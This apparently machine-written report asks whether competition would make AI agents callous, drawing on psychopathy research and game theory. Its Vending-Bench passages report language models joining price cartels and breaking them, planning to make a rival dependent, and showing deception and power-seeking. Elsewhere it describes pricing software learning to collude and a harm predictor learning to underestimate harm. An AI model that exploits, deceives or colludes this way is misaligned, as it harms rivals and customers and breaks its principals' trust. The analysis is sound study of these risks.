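# Would competing AI agents become psychopathic by default?

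## What the question means

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision, and most are now built on large language models. They buy and sell, negotiate, and write and run code. Increasingly they deal with other agents whose owners want different things, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) predicts that such dealings will become common. One danger it lists is that training or choosing agents by their success against others could favour selfishness, deceit and spite, as evolution plausibly did in humans. This report is about a narrower question, whether competition would lead AI agents to treat others as human psychopaths do, even if nobody intended it.

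Suppose two AI agents trade on behalf of two small drinks wholesalers. One wholesaler is short of stock and cash before a holiday weekend. The other's agent works out that this rival has no other supplier, so it will accept delivery now on ruinous credit terms. The agent also predicts that the first repayment will fall due before the rival's own customers pay, and that the rival will fail in about two months. It offers the deal and the rival accepts. Every prediction proves correct, and the rival fails.

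"Understanding" can mean several things. This agent understood its rival's financial position better than the rival did, but forecasting a bankruptcy requires only a model of the rival's accounts, not a model of its mind.

The agent may have no theory of mind, meaning that it cannot infer what another agent believes, wants or feels. It then sets its price from the accounts alone and does harm without representing the victim at all. Or it may have a theory of mind but lack automatic perspective-taking, which is representing another's viewpoint without choosing to, even when doing so does not help with the task. Such an agent models its rival's beliefs only while they bear on the price, and does not consider what happens to the rival's owner afterwards. Finally, the agent may lack concern. It then represents the ruin in full, including the owner's distress, but gives it no weight for its own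 sake.

One way to tell these apart is to give the agent the missing information without making it search, by stating plainly that the deal will bankrupt the other firm and its owner will lose her savings. If ignorance or inattention caused the harm, the agent should now offer softer terms. If it lacks concern, it will keep the same terms or use the information to bargain harder. An agent might lack both concern and theory of mind, in which case improving its understanding of others would make it better at exploiting them.

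Simulations have already produced mild versions of the case. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several language models each manage a vending machine at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock. A seller can do that by following a rule to charge more when the buyer has run out, without modelling anybody, so the episode fits any of the three explanations.

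### Psychopathy, and why the word is an analogy

In people, psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, rule-breaking conduct. It comes in degrees. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) judged in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* that several lines of research support treating it as a maladaptive variant of normal personality rather than a separate kind. Psychopathy differs from antisocial personality disorder, which *Antisocial personality disorder and therapeutic pessimism* describes as a broader diagnosis that is based largely on behaviour and includes fewer traits such as callousness and shallow emotion.

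The standard tool for assessing psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which Robert Hare published in 1991. An assessor interviews the person, reads their institutional file and scores 20 items at 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. Researchers usually use a cut-off of 30, a convention from North American prisons. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, a study that used the German version of the checklist, cites a recommended cut-off of 25 for international use. Most of the items fall into two factors. Factor 1 has eight interpersonal and affective items, such as glibness, manipulation and lack of empathy. Factor 2 has ten items on lifestyle and antisocial conduct, such as impulsivity and juvenile delinquency.

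Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on how it is measured. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults from the general population and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%, but only 1.2% when psychopathy was measured with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). In prisons, the share can reach 25%, according to Radecki, Maurer and colleagues' *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (2026).

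Radecki and colleagues also divide empathy into understanding another person's mental states, sharing that person's feelings, and feeling concern for the person's well-being. This division helps with the trading agent. Among their 804 prisoners, the men who scored 30 or more reported both less perspective-taking and less concern than the men who scored 20 or less. When the researchers controlled for each man's answers on the other empathy scale, only the gap in concern remained. This suggests that a lack of concern is the mark of high psychopathy, but the evidence is not strong, because the men filled in the empathy questionnaire themselves and psychopathy includes deceit. Experiments that measure offenders' perspective-taking directly also complicate this conclusion.

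None of this works as a diagnosis of a program, because the checklist presupposes a childhood, a criminal record and the possibility of parole. Its second factor, which includes impulsivity, also fits badly, since an agent that waits two months for a competitor to fail is not impulsive. *Validation of the Psychopathic Processing and Personality Assessment in the Czech Republic* repeats the criticism that the PCL-R counts criminal behaviour as a symptom of psychopathy, which makes it circular to explain criminal behaviour by psychopathy. It is equally circular to label an agent psychopathic because it exploits others and then explain the exploitation by the label.

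The mechanisms differ too. People with psychopathy respond less strongly than most people to others' distress. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) states that language models lack the affective machinery for such a response. Someone who doubts this can still accept that psychopathy is a departure from what is normal for humans, and that language models have no comparable norm.

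Some writers still compare AI systems to psychopaths. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that an AI system's displays of empathy, like a psychopath's, are convincing imitations without the feeling that would make them dependable. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave language models standardised psychological tests and found that the large ones outscored humans, including psychology students, at understanding others' thoughts and emotions, but scored significantly below human participants on sharing those emotions. On paper, this is close to the textbook profile of a psychopath, but the same study presents the combination as an advantage for emotional support, because such a system does not tire or take sides. The scores do not establish how a model will act. They also describe only what it writes, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a reply can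 identify a feeling correctly without conveying warmth, or sound warm while misreading the situation.

For a machine, the analogy is useful only for asking whether an agent exploits others and which of the three deficits explains it. Concern in this sense does not require emotion. An agent that gives up profit to spare a stranger, and gains nothing by it, gives weight to the stranger's welfare whether or not it feels anything.

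### How competition can act on an agent

Competition can change a population of agents without changing any individual agent. This happens through selection, in which people or market forces keep and copy the agents or strategies that get better results and drop the others. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Vallinder and Hughes, in which language-model agents played a repeated cooperation game over several generations and later agents inherited the successful strategies. Cooperation stayed high in populations built on Claude and declined in those built on GPT-4.

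Reward learning changes a single agent's behaviour by training it on the rewards it receives. Hammond and colleagues warn that pricing software trained this way can learn to collude, without its developers intending it, because collusion is profitable. They cite German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing algorithms spread from 2017 and their adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers. Margins are only indirect evidence of what the software learned. Still, the example suggests that training among rivals need not produce aggression, since the programs may have learned not to undercut one another, at motorists' expense.

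Situational pressure changes how an agent behaves, without any copying or retraining, because rivals are present or because someone has told the agent that it has rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running a simulated vending business, planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". To show that the rivalry caused this plan, one would have to compare the same model running the same business without competitors.

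Hammond and colleagues use "selection pressure" more broadly, to include the step-by-step adjustment of a model during training, but they distinguish it from competitive pressure, which can be present even where nothing adapts. The distinction between the three routes matters because their effects differ in how long they last. A response to the situation may disappear when the rivals do, whereas a habit learned in training can persist in settings without rivals. The routes mix in practice. A company trains a model on rewards, customers keep it or drop it, and it meets competitors in use.

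### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game-theory model of the temptation these agents face. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the outcomes are as follows (row player's payoff first).

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

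A player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other player does, with 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

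A price agreement has much the same structure. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to two competing models and soon sold below it. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, Sol proposed a floor of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol then charged $2.14. The breach cost Sol one cent of a 65-cent margin on each bottle and made it the cheapest seller on the street. "Cooperation" here means only cooperation among the players. The agreement was a cartel, and customers were better off when Sol broke it.

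Defection is also weaker evidence of callousness than it looks. A player may defect out of greed for the 5 or fear of the 0, and may do so despite some concern for the other. Suppose that an agent values its own payoff plus *w* times the other's, where *w* is the weight it gives to the other's welfare. Facing a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3*w* by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it cooperates only if *w* is greater than 2/3. Facing a defector, it gets 5*w* by cooperating and 1 + *w* by defecting, so it cooperates only if *w* is greater than 1/4. (The threshold is lower there because the agent gives up 1 to give the other 4; with a cooperator, it gives up 2 to give the other 3.) An agent with *w* = 0.2 therefore always defects, as does an agent with no concern (*w* = 0), so a single round doesn't distinguish them. A better test of concern is a choice in which the agent gives up very little to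 spare the other and gets nothing in return.

The dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Their combined payoff ranges from 2 to 6, depending on what they do. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-handed poker, one side's gain is always the other's loss. A chess program's crushing win is no evidence about its disposition, because the rules allow no outcome that is better for both players. Exploitation is evidence about an agent's disposition only when an outcome good for both sides was available. Hammond and colleagues hold that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive.

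Scoring can turn one sort of game into the other. If a tournament rewards each player of the prisoner's dilemma for the difference between its own payoff and its opponent's, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, while defecting against a cooperator is worth 5. This is the formula above with *w* = −1. The organisers may have meant only to find out who plays best, but they have in effect rewarded spite, because each player now gains by accepting a loss that makes its opponent lose more.

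### What "by default" claims

A trait arises by default if it arises without measures designed specifically to prevent or produce it. An agent instructed to maximise profit is still in the default condition, but an agent instructed to bankrupt its competitors is not, nor is one trained against deception.

A default can be strong or weak, and an easy precaution may be enough to change it, so "by default" does not mean "inevitably". The question is also limited to callousness that arises from competition. Some writers hold that advanced AI would be a "ruthless sociopath" merely because it pursues goals, but if they are right, this would be true even of an agent that had never had a competitor.

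Under this definition, tests on released language models do not show the default directly, because developers train nearly all of these models to behave acceptably. A model that behaves well may do so because of that training. If a model exploits its rivals despite the training, competition may not be the cause. Models learn from human writing, and Hammond and colleagues note that they can pick up human tendencies such as vengefulness from it. A model may also have learned from business stories how a ruthless trader talks.

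Models from a single company already differ in their conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and showed none of the deception and power-seeking that Andon Labs had found in them. Claude Fable 5, tested less than two weeks later, showed both again. Opus 4.8 also performed worse in the simulated business. One comparison cannot show that its better conduct caused the worse results. If it did, operators who chose agents by profit alone would drop the better-behaved model, and would select for callousness without intending to.

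## What people with psychopathy understand about others

Most studies find that people with psychopathy can work out what others believe and want. This is unsurprising, since manipulating people usually requires some idea of both. But they may not think about what others believe and want unless they have a reason to.

### The dot-counting experiment

The main evidence for this comes from a prison study. *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers, 2018) tested 106 male offenders and scored each man for psychopathy on the PCL-R. In the task, participants see a picture of a room with dots on its walls. A cartoon figure, the avatar, faces one wall and cannot see any dots behind him. In each trial, the participant is given a number and told whether to judge from his own viewpoint or the avatar's. He then answers whether that many dots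 are visible from that viewpoint.

In some trials the two views agree. In others there might be one dot in front of the avatar and one behind it, so that the participant sees two dots and the avatar sees one. The avatar's view is irrelevant when participants judge their own, but most people are slower to confirm that they see two dots when the avatar sees only one. Psychologists call this slowing altercentric interference. Someone who took 700 milliseconds when the views agreed and 760 when they differed would show 60 milliseconds of it. Psychologists usually interpret it as automatic perspective-taking, meaning that the person has worked out what the avatar sees without intending to. Egocentric interference is the reverse, in which the participant's own view slows his judgment of the avatar's.

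Men with higher psychopathy scores could report the avatar's view when the task required it, but they showed less altercentric interference, meaning that the avatar's view distracted them less when it was irrelevant. This pattern was also stronger in men with more assault charges. Egocentric interference, the distraction caused by their own view, stayed about the same as scores rose. In a Yale University statement that Medical Xpress (2018) published, Baskin-Sommers said that psychopaths seem able to consider other people's thoughts, but only when they have a specific goal in doing so.

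If this is right, they resemble the trading agent that models its rival's beliefs only while they bear on the price.

### What happens when someone asks

The experiment would explain why people with psychopathy often do well on ordinary tests of theory of mind. Richell and colleagues (2003) gave 19 psychopathic men and 18 others the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people choose the word that best describes the mental state of someone whose eyes they see in a photograph. The psychopathic men showed no impairment. People take this test at their own pace and know they are supposed to think about another person, so deliberate effort is enough to do well.

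"No impairment" is probably a little too strong. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory of mind tasks (r = −0.126). That correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Song and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 388 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and Richell and colleagues had 37. In samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was −0.107, and the data were compatible with no relationship.

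People with psychopathy may be slightly worse at deliberate theory of mind, but the difference is far too small to explain severe callousness. The pooled result doesn't test Drayton and colleagues' claim about automatic perspective-taking, because Song and colleagues left out tasks that measured only reaction times.

Studies of children have found similar results. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, boys with psychopathic tendencies all scored the maximum of 14 on questions about what one person thinks, or thinks that another person thinks. Comparison boys averaged 13.93 and autistic boys 13.2. These scores rule out a major weakness in understanding what others think, though the questions were evidently too easy to reveal a subtle one.

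*Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* tested 92 healthy adults with a film about social situations and counted how often they read too much into the characters' minds. People who scored higher on meanness, the callous and exploitative part of psychopathy, made fewer of these errors. They may be more accurate, or they may speculate less about other people.

Meffert and colleagues (2013) found a similar contrast in how the brain responds to other people's feelings. When most people watch someone being touched or hurt, brain regions that handle their own actions and sensations also become active, which neuroscientists call a vicarious response. The researchers scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 control subjects while they watched videos of emotional interactions between hands, and again while they experienced similar interactions themselves. The offenders'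 vicarious responses were weaker than the controls' when they simply watched. When the researchers told both groups to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, the difference shrank markedly but did not disappear.

*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most earlier experiments recorded how people with psychopathy reacted to pictures or sounds without asking them to do anything. A weak reaction under those conditions shows that they do not respond normally, but it does not show that they are unable to, because they may pay less attention to emotional material or be less motivated to respond to it.

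However, instructing people with psychopathy to take another person's perspective does not always produce a normal response. Philip Deming and colleagues tested emotional perspective-taking by showing 94 incarcerated men pictures of two people interacting, with one person's face hidden. PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective* reports their finding that psychopathy was associated with reduced activity for fear in particular. Brain activity can also differ when people answer correctly. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes two studies that found such a difference, although people with psychopathic traits judged others' emotions as well as the control subjects did.

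Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025) summarises a finding that offenders high in psychopathy showed increased activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, when they imagined other people in pain. The researchers suggested that some of these offenders may find others' pain rewarding. The region is also active when people pursue goals in general, so its activity is only weak evidence that they felt pleasure. But if the researchers are right, getting such a person to imagine a victim's pain could do more harm than good.

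Autism is a reason not to put too much weight on spontaneous responses. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss data suggesting that autistic people's vicarious responses can also be relatively normal when they are told to empathise and abnormal when they are not. Autism is not defined by callousness or manipulation, so weak spontaneous responses cannot be enough to make someone psychopathic, and something else must distinguish the two conditions. *Dissecting empathy* reports that, in children, psychopathic traits are associated with reduced sharing of others' feelings, and autism with difficulty understanding others' perspectives.

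### Attention as a rival explanation

An avatar that faces left may draw the participant's eyes to the left, as an arrow would. This would help him when all the dots are on that side and slow him down when some are on the other side. He would then show altercentric interference without having represented what the avatar sees.

To test this, researchers have replaced the avatar with objects. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* cites a 2014 experiment in which an arrow produced similar effects. *Beyond avatars and arrows* reports interference even with an unfamiliar figure that had no features of an agent. However, some participants were told the figure was an alien, so they may have assumed it had a visual perspective. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* bases the conclusion in its title on tests of adults, schoolchildren and children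 who had recently gained their sight.

Other evidence suggests that the avatar does more than direct attention. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which an avatar, an arrow and a two-coloured block all caused interference, but the avatar caused the most. The effect correlated with participants' self-reported empathy and perspective-taking only when they saw the avatar. In another experiment, White participants took the perspective of a White avatar more often than that of a Black one. This is hard to explain if the avatar only directs attention, unless people look more at figures who resemble them. The same article nevertheless calls the evidence that attention explains the effect sizable. Most likely, attention accounts for part of the effect and perspective-taking for the rest.

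The mixture is especially a problem for the prison result, because people with psychopathy also seem to attend unusually narrowly to whatever they are doing. *The interplay of attention and emotion* (2013) found that psychopathic offenders had reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in responding to threats, only if they were already occupied with another task when the threatening information appeared. A man who ignores threats to himself while he is busy might ignore an avatar for the same reason. The correlation with assault charges doesn't show which explanation is right, since a man who notices little beyond his immediate goal might also be more violent.

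The obvious experiment is to give prisoners both the avatar and arrow versions of the task. If psychopathy reduces interference equally in both, attention explains the reduction. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* described Drayton and colleagues' study as the only known one of the dot task and psychopathy, and proposed another with people outside prison.

The closest thing to a replication, *Confusing my viewpoint with his* (Bigot, Tiberi and colleagues, 2023), had a different result. It compared 21 forensic inpatients with antisocial personality disorder and 19 people from the community on a related task. When the two viewpoints conflicted, the patients made errors 19% of the time and the community group 4%. But the patients were not significantly more self-focused. They seem to have mixed up the two views, whereas the men in Drayton and colleagues' study were good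 at keeping out the avatar's view. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the sample was small and the diagnosis is broader than psychopathy, but it means the claim about automatic perspective-taking depends on one study.

### Learning from punishment

Psychopathy also includes impulsive, rule-breaking conduct, which a failure to think about others does not obviously explain. Blair and colleagues (2004) looked for a cause in how people learn. They showed psychopathic and non-psychopathic participants eight numbers, one at a time, ten times each. Pressing the space bar won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points for four of the numbers and lost the same amounts for the other four. Not pressing had no effect. Participants had to learn by trial and error which numbers to respond to.

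In this task, an omission error is failing to press at a number that wins points, and a passive avoidance error is pressing at one that loses points. Someone who learned nothing and always pressed would make 40 passive avoidance errors and no omission errors, and would finish with no points because the gains and losses cancel out. Someone who knew from the start which numbers won points would finish with 41,010.

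The psychopathic participants made about as many omission errors as the others, and both groups made fewer as the reward increased. But the psychopathic participants made many more passive avoidance errors, and only the others made fewer of these as the losses grew. So the psychopathic participants learned normally from winning but poorly from losing. A general urge to press the key doesn't explain this well, since it should also have reduced their omission errors.

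### A missing faculty or a different motive

An essay on how to avoid building psychopathic AI combines the two experiments into one account, which attributes the callous and manipulative side of psychopathy mainly to weak automatic perspective-taking, and the impulsive and antisocial side mainly to poor learning from punishment. On this view, most people cannot help thinking about how their actions affect others, but a psychopath can choose to do so when it is useful. This makes cruelty easier for him because he does not have to think about the victim. The essay acknowledges that no single mechanism explains all of these traits.

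Its proposal for AI follows from that diagnosis. Before acting, an agent would list its possible actions, predict how each would affect other people as those people would see it, and combine those predictions with its own estimate of each action's value. The designers would make this procedure impossible to skip. To make the predictions, the agent would need a model of what people value. The essay compares this to inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from someone's behaviour what rewards they are pursuing.

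How much the compulsory prediction step would achieve depends on how the agent combines the predictions. Suppose that harsh terms would earn the trading agent 10 and cost the other firm 50, while mild terms would earn it 6 and cost the firm nothing. If the agent gives the firm's welfare a weight of *w*, harsh terms are worth 10 − 50*w* and mild terms 6, so it chooses mild terms if *w* is greater than 0.08. An agent with *w* = 0.5 therefore chooses mild terms, but only if it predicts the firm's loss, while an agent with *w* = 0 chooses harsh terms however accurately it predicts that loss. The compulsory step helps an agent that has some concern for the victim but would otherwise overlook it, whereas an agent without concern would need a higher *w*.

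If developers train the predictor and the rest of the agent on the same profits, the predictor may learn to underestimate harm, because low estimates let the agent take more profitable actions.

In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to its talk of "deficits". He argued that if most people enjoy frightening films and one person does not, that person isn't necessarily impaired. People may differ in how rewarding or unpleasant they find things. Most people find it rewarding to think about others, so they do it constantly and form a habit. People with psychopathy may find it unrewarding and never form the habit. The dot task would then detect the result of a lifelong lack of interest. Byrnes offered this as a possibility and did not claim much confidence in it.

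He treated the number game in the same way. The psychopathic participants may have found losses less unpleasant, or cared less about points than about having fun. He expected them to do better than everyone else in a game where fear of losses makes people play badly. The dot task is a little like such a game, because ignoring the avatar helps a man judge his own view. Some evolutionary theorists go further. *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* (Krupp, Sewall and colleagues, 2012) argues that psychopathy is a strategy that worked for our ancestors and not a disorder.

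Byrnes also doubted that children become considerate mainly because others punish them for being inconsiderate. In twin and adoption studies, the home people grew up in has little effect on how they behave as adults, although parents reward and punish their children constantly. He predicted that a psychopath raised with only praise and rewards would still be a psychopath.

Some evidence favours a difference in motive. *Thinking about Others' Minds* notes that children with conduct problems and callous traits can be aggressive even when someone is visibly distressed, especially if they stand to gain. If a child sees the distress and continues, failing to think of it cannot fully explain the aggression. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* found that dementia patients who were less averse to harming others had more callous and egocentric traits.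 The patients' overall psychopathy ratings were not significantly related to their aversion to harming themselves, which suggests that they had not become indifferent to harm in general. However, dementia damages a brain that once worked differently, so these findings may not apply to lifelong psychopathy.

The essay's division of psychopathy into two sides, each with its own cause, is also doubtful. If insensitivity to bad outcomes caused the antisocial side, people who score high on Factor 2 of the PCL-R should respond weakly to threats. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019) pooled studies of male offenders and found that the strength of their responses to threats had a correlation of −0.22 with Factor 1 and practically none with Factor 2. Responding to a threat differs from learning from a loss, but the two are similar enough for this result to be evidence against the essay.

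Studies of perspective-taking have conflicting results. Song and colleagues found that interpersonal and affective traits went with slightly worse theory of mind than antisocial traits did, which is consistent with the essay. A study covered in PsyPost's *Researchers map the specific empathy blind spots* found that only antisocial traits went with a poorer understanding of others, while callous people shared others' feelings less and felt less concern.

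The motive explanation is more plausible on balance, because it accounts for callousness towards a victim in plain view and holds even if the dot task does not measure what its designers intended. But both explanations could be true. Someone who starts with little concern for others may develop a habit of not thinking about them, and that habit could itself cause harm.

### What each reading predicts for an AI

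Response times in a dot task would not mean the same thing for an AI as for a prisoner, so a test for AIs has to measure choices instead. Suppose the trading agent receives two messages while setting its price, neither relevant to the price. One is a warning that the other firm's owner will lose her savings, and the other is a warning that the agent's own warehouse is about to flood.

If narrow attention is the problem, the agent will miss both messages. If it lacks automatic perspective-taking or concern, it will respond to the flood but keep its terms the same. Its designers can tell which it lacks by requiring it to state how the deal affects the owner, since only an agent with some concern would then soften its terms.

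Byrnes's suggestion about habits leads to another prediction. If people consider others because they find it rewarding, then an agent that developers reward for the other firm's welfare should start to predict that firm's troubles without instruction. An agent that predicts them only because of a compulsory step should stop when someone removes the step. (Whether concern could also arise as a by-product of learning, with nobody rewarding it, is a separate question.)

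The AI equivalent of poor learning from punishment is harder to identify. The essay predicts that future agents will develop separate systems for seeking good outcomes and avoiding bad ones, as brains seem to have, and argues that developers should make sure both can learn. It warns that developers may neglect punishment because it seems cruel, or because it is easier to specify what an agent should do than everything it should not.

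But most current methods train an agent on a single number that combines gains and losses. In Blair and colleagues' game, such an agent would compare −700 for pressing with 0 for not pressing. If the designers added 700 to both, it would compare 0 with 700 and should learn the same choice, although the punishment would now be a missed reward. The agent has no separate capacity for learning from punishment, so no such capacity can fail. If it keeps harming others, the more likely reason is that the harm never lowered its reward.

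## Whether competition favours understanding one's rivals

The simplest way competing agents could resemble psychopaths is by lacking a theory of mind. They might never acquire one, or competition might eliminate it because it uses more resources than it brings in. Both are unlikely for agents that regularly face capable rivals. But competition rewards understanding others only where it affects results, so it could produce agents that understand their rivals well and give no thought to anyone else.

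### Learning to predict people

Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that theory of mind should emerge in any system that learns to predict the world, provided it has enough capacity and data. People's actions often depend on things an observer cannot see, such as their beliefs. A shopkeeper who expects a delivery tomorrow will turn down an offer of stock today, even if the delivery van has already broken down. A system that tracks the van but not her beliefs will wrongly expect her to buy. Training that rewards accurate prediction should therefore favour theory of mind, even if nobody intended it.

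Language models are first trained to predict text that people wrote, which is full of cases like the shopkeeper's. If Millidge is right, an agent built on such a model has learned something about minds before it meets a competitor. But a system could make some of these predictions using shortcuts, such as noticing the phrases writers tend to use when a character is mistaken. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect theory of mind but doesn't show how good it will be.

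Millidge also argues that this ability can exist without any concern for others. The example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because it would need unlimited computing power. AIXI could simulate a person's mental state perfectly, but it would do so only to exploit the person better, and it would feel nothing if it caused them distress. The example shows that accurate prediction doesn't require concern, but real agents may not resemble AIXI. Millidge thinks that agents which learn to predict their own rewards may come to care about others.

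### What evolution rewards

Biologists have long suspected that competition made primates good at reading one another. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Humphrey proposed and Byrne and Whiten developed, primates became clever by competing within their groups for food and mates, often through deception. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* notes that deception is more frequent in species with a relatively large neocortex. It also raises the objection that the hypothesis doesn't explain why animals would form close groups if other members exploit them.

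Comparisons between species give the hypothesis only mixed support. *Reading wild minds* analysed how seven primate species played simple competitive games against humans. Species with larger brains had more sophisticated theory of mind, but species living in larger groups did not. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* found that the two kinds of macaque had similar theory of mind, whereas the despotic species should have done better if harsh social competition sharpened it. Rivalry may also not be the only cause of greater intelligence. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, used simulated neural networks to show that deciding when to cooperate can also select for it.

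*Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) uses simulations to vary the amount of competition while holding everything else fixed. The simulated agents differ only in how deeply they reason about one another. A level-0 agent has no theory of mind and learns how often its opponent makes each choice. A level-1 agent assumes that its opponent is a level-0 agent and works out what that opponent expects. A level-2 agent must also work out which of these two types it is facing, and so on up to level 4. The agents play repeated games, and types that earn more become more common.

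In a purely competitive game, the agents died out level by level, starting with level 0, until only level 4 was left. In a game that rewarded coordination, the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2. When the two games were mixed, level-0 agents survived only if each pair met just once. So competition favoured deeper theory of mind than cooperation did, which is the opposite of what the literal comparison with psychopathy suggests. Devaine and colleagues also note that their agents choose the selfish option at every level in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

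Theory of mind also helps when circumstances keep changing, because what an agent learns about a rival in one situation can carry over to another. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) models this with players who move in turn and know their own preferences but not each other's. New outcomes keep entering the game. Naive players learn what to do in each situation separately, while sophisticated players learn other players' preferences from their choices.

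The sophisticated players have much less to learn. In the simplest version, two players have two options each, so a game can end in four ways. With 20 possible outcomes, there are 160,000 ways to assign outcomes to the four endings, and each is a different game. But there are only 190 pairs of outcomes that a rival might have to choose between. A player who has learned how a rival ranks each pair can predict its choice in any of these games, including ones that neither has played before.

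When new outcomes arrived at an intermediate rate, a sophisticated strategy took over the population, even if it carried a small penalty in every game. When they arrived too fast, no player could keep up. When they arrived slowly, naive players had already seen most situations, and the sophisticated strategy's penalty could give them the advantage. An agent trading in a changing market probably faces an intermediate rate, but one that sets the same price every day against the same competitor may not.

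Robalino and Robson say that the sophisticated players need not literally think about other players' preferences, as long as they act as though they have learned them. Selection of this kind therefore favours agents that can anticipate others, whether or not anything inside those agents resembles human understanding.

### When modelling an opponent is not worth the cost

Devaine and colleagues used a version of matching pennies as their competitive game. Each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 from the second, and if they differ, the first player loses 1 to the second. The equilibrium strategy is to show heads half the time, at random, which earns an average of 0 against any opponent and requires no knowledge of that opponent.

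If the second player shows heads 60% of the time, equilibrium play still earns the first player 0. But if the first player notices the pattern and always shows heads, it wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. Modelling this opponent is therefore worthwhile only if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.2 a round. Against an opponent that shows heads 51% of the time, modelling earns at most 0.02 a round, and against an opponent at equilibrium it earns nothing.

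A player can notice that an opponent prefers heads just by counting past choices, which is not theory of mind. Theory of mind starts to matter when the opponent is counting too. After the player shows a run of heads, the opponent will expect another and show tails. A player who foresees this will also show tails and win. Foreseeing every move would earn the player 1 a round, five times what it earned by exploiting the bias. In the simulations by Devaine and colleagues, level-0 agents were almost always wrong about what a level-1 opponent would do next.

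Devaine and colleagues added equilibrium players, which don't need theory of mind, to their population and found that no combination of conditions made them evolutionarily stable. Nobody can exploit an equilibrium player, but it misses the gains that deeper reasoners make against weaker players.

The result depends on deeper reasoning carrying no penalty. In matching pennies, two equally deep reasoners score an average of 0 against each other. Once only deep reasoners remain, even a small penalty for reasoning would leave them worse off than players who just use the equilibrium strategy, so equilibrium players could then spread. If those players later became careless and predictable, modelling them would be an advantage again.

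An earlier model by Stahl is less favourable to theory of mind, because smarter players in it had no advantage over players who happened to take the right action (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024, *Evolution of a theory of mind*). Robalino and Robson respond that no fixed rule stays right when new situations keep arising. According to Lenaerts and colleagues, Qi and Vul similarly found that agents with theory of mind come to dominate when there is uncertainty about the game.

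Equilibrium play also offers much less protection outside two-player zero-sum games. Suppose two agents have to agree on a delivery day, and one prefers Monday and the other Friday. Agreement is worth 2 to the agent that gets its preferred day and 1 to the other. If they name different days, both get nothing. An agent that knows nothing about the other can guarantee itself only 2/3 on average, by naming its preferred day a third of the time. If it can predict the other's choice, it can name the same day and get at least 1. The other agent also benefits from this prediction, whereas in matching pennies it would lose.

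Some mixed-motive games don't reward predicting a rival. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent will defect whatever it expects the other player to do. Prediction matters more when the game is repeated, although some fixed rules, called extortion strategies, can then exploit a partner without predicting what the partner will do.

Lenaerts and colleagues studied the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or letting a pot double. The player who ends the game takes 80% of the pot and leaves the rest to the other. In one version, the pot starts at 0.5 and there are four turns. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last turn will end the game immediately, taking 0.4 and leaving 0.1. If both players had waited until the third turn, the first player would have got 1.6 and the second 0.4.

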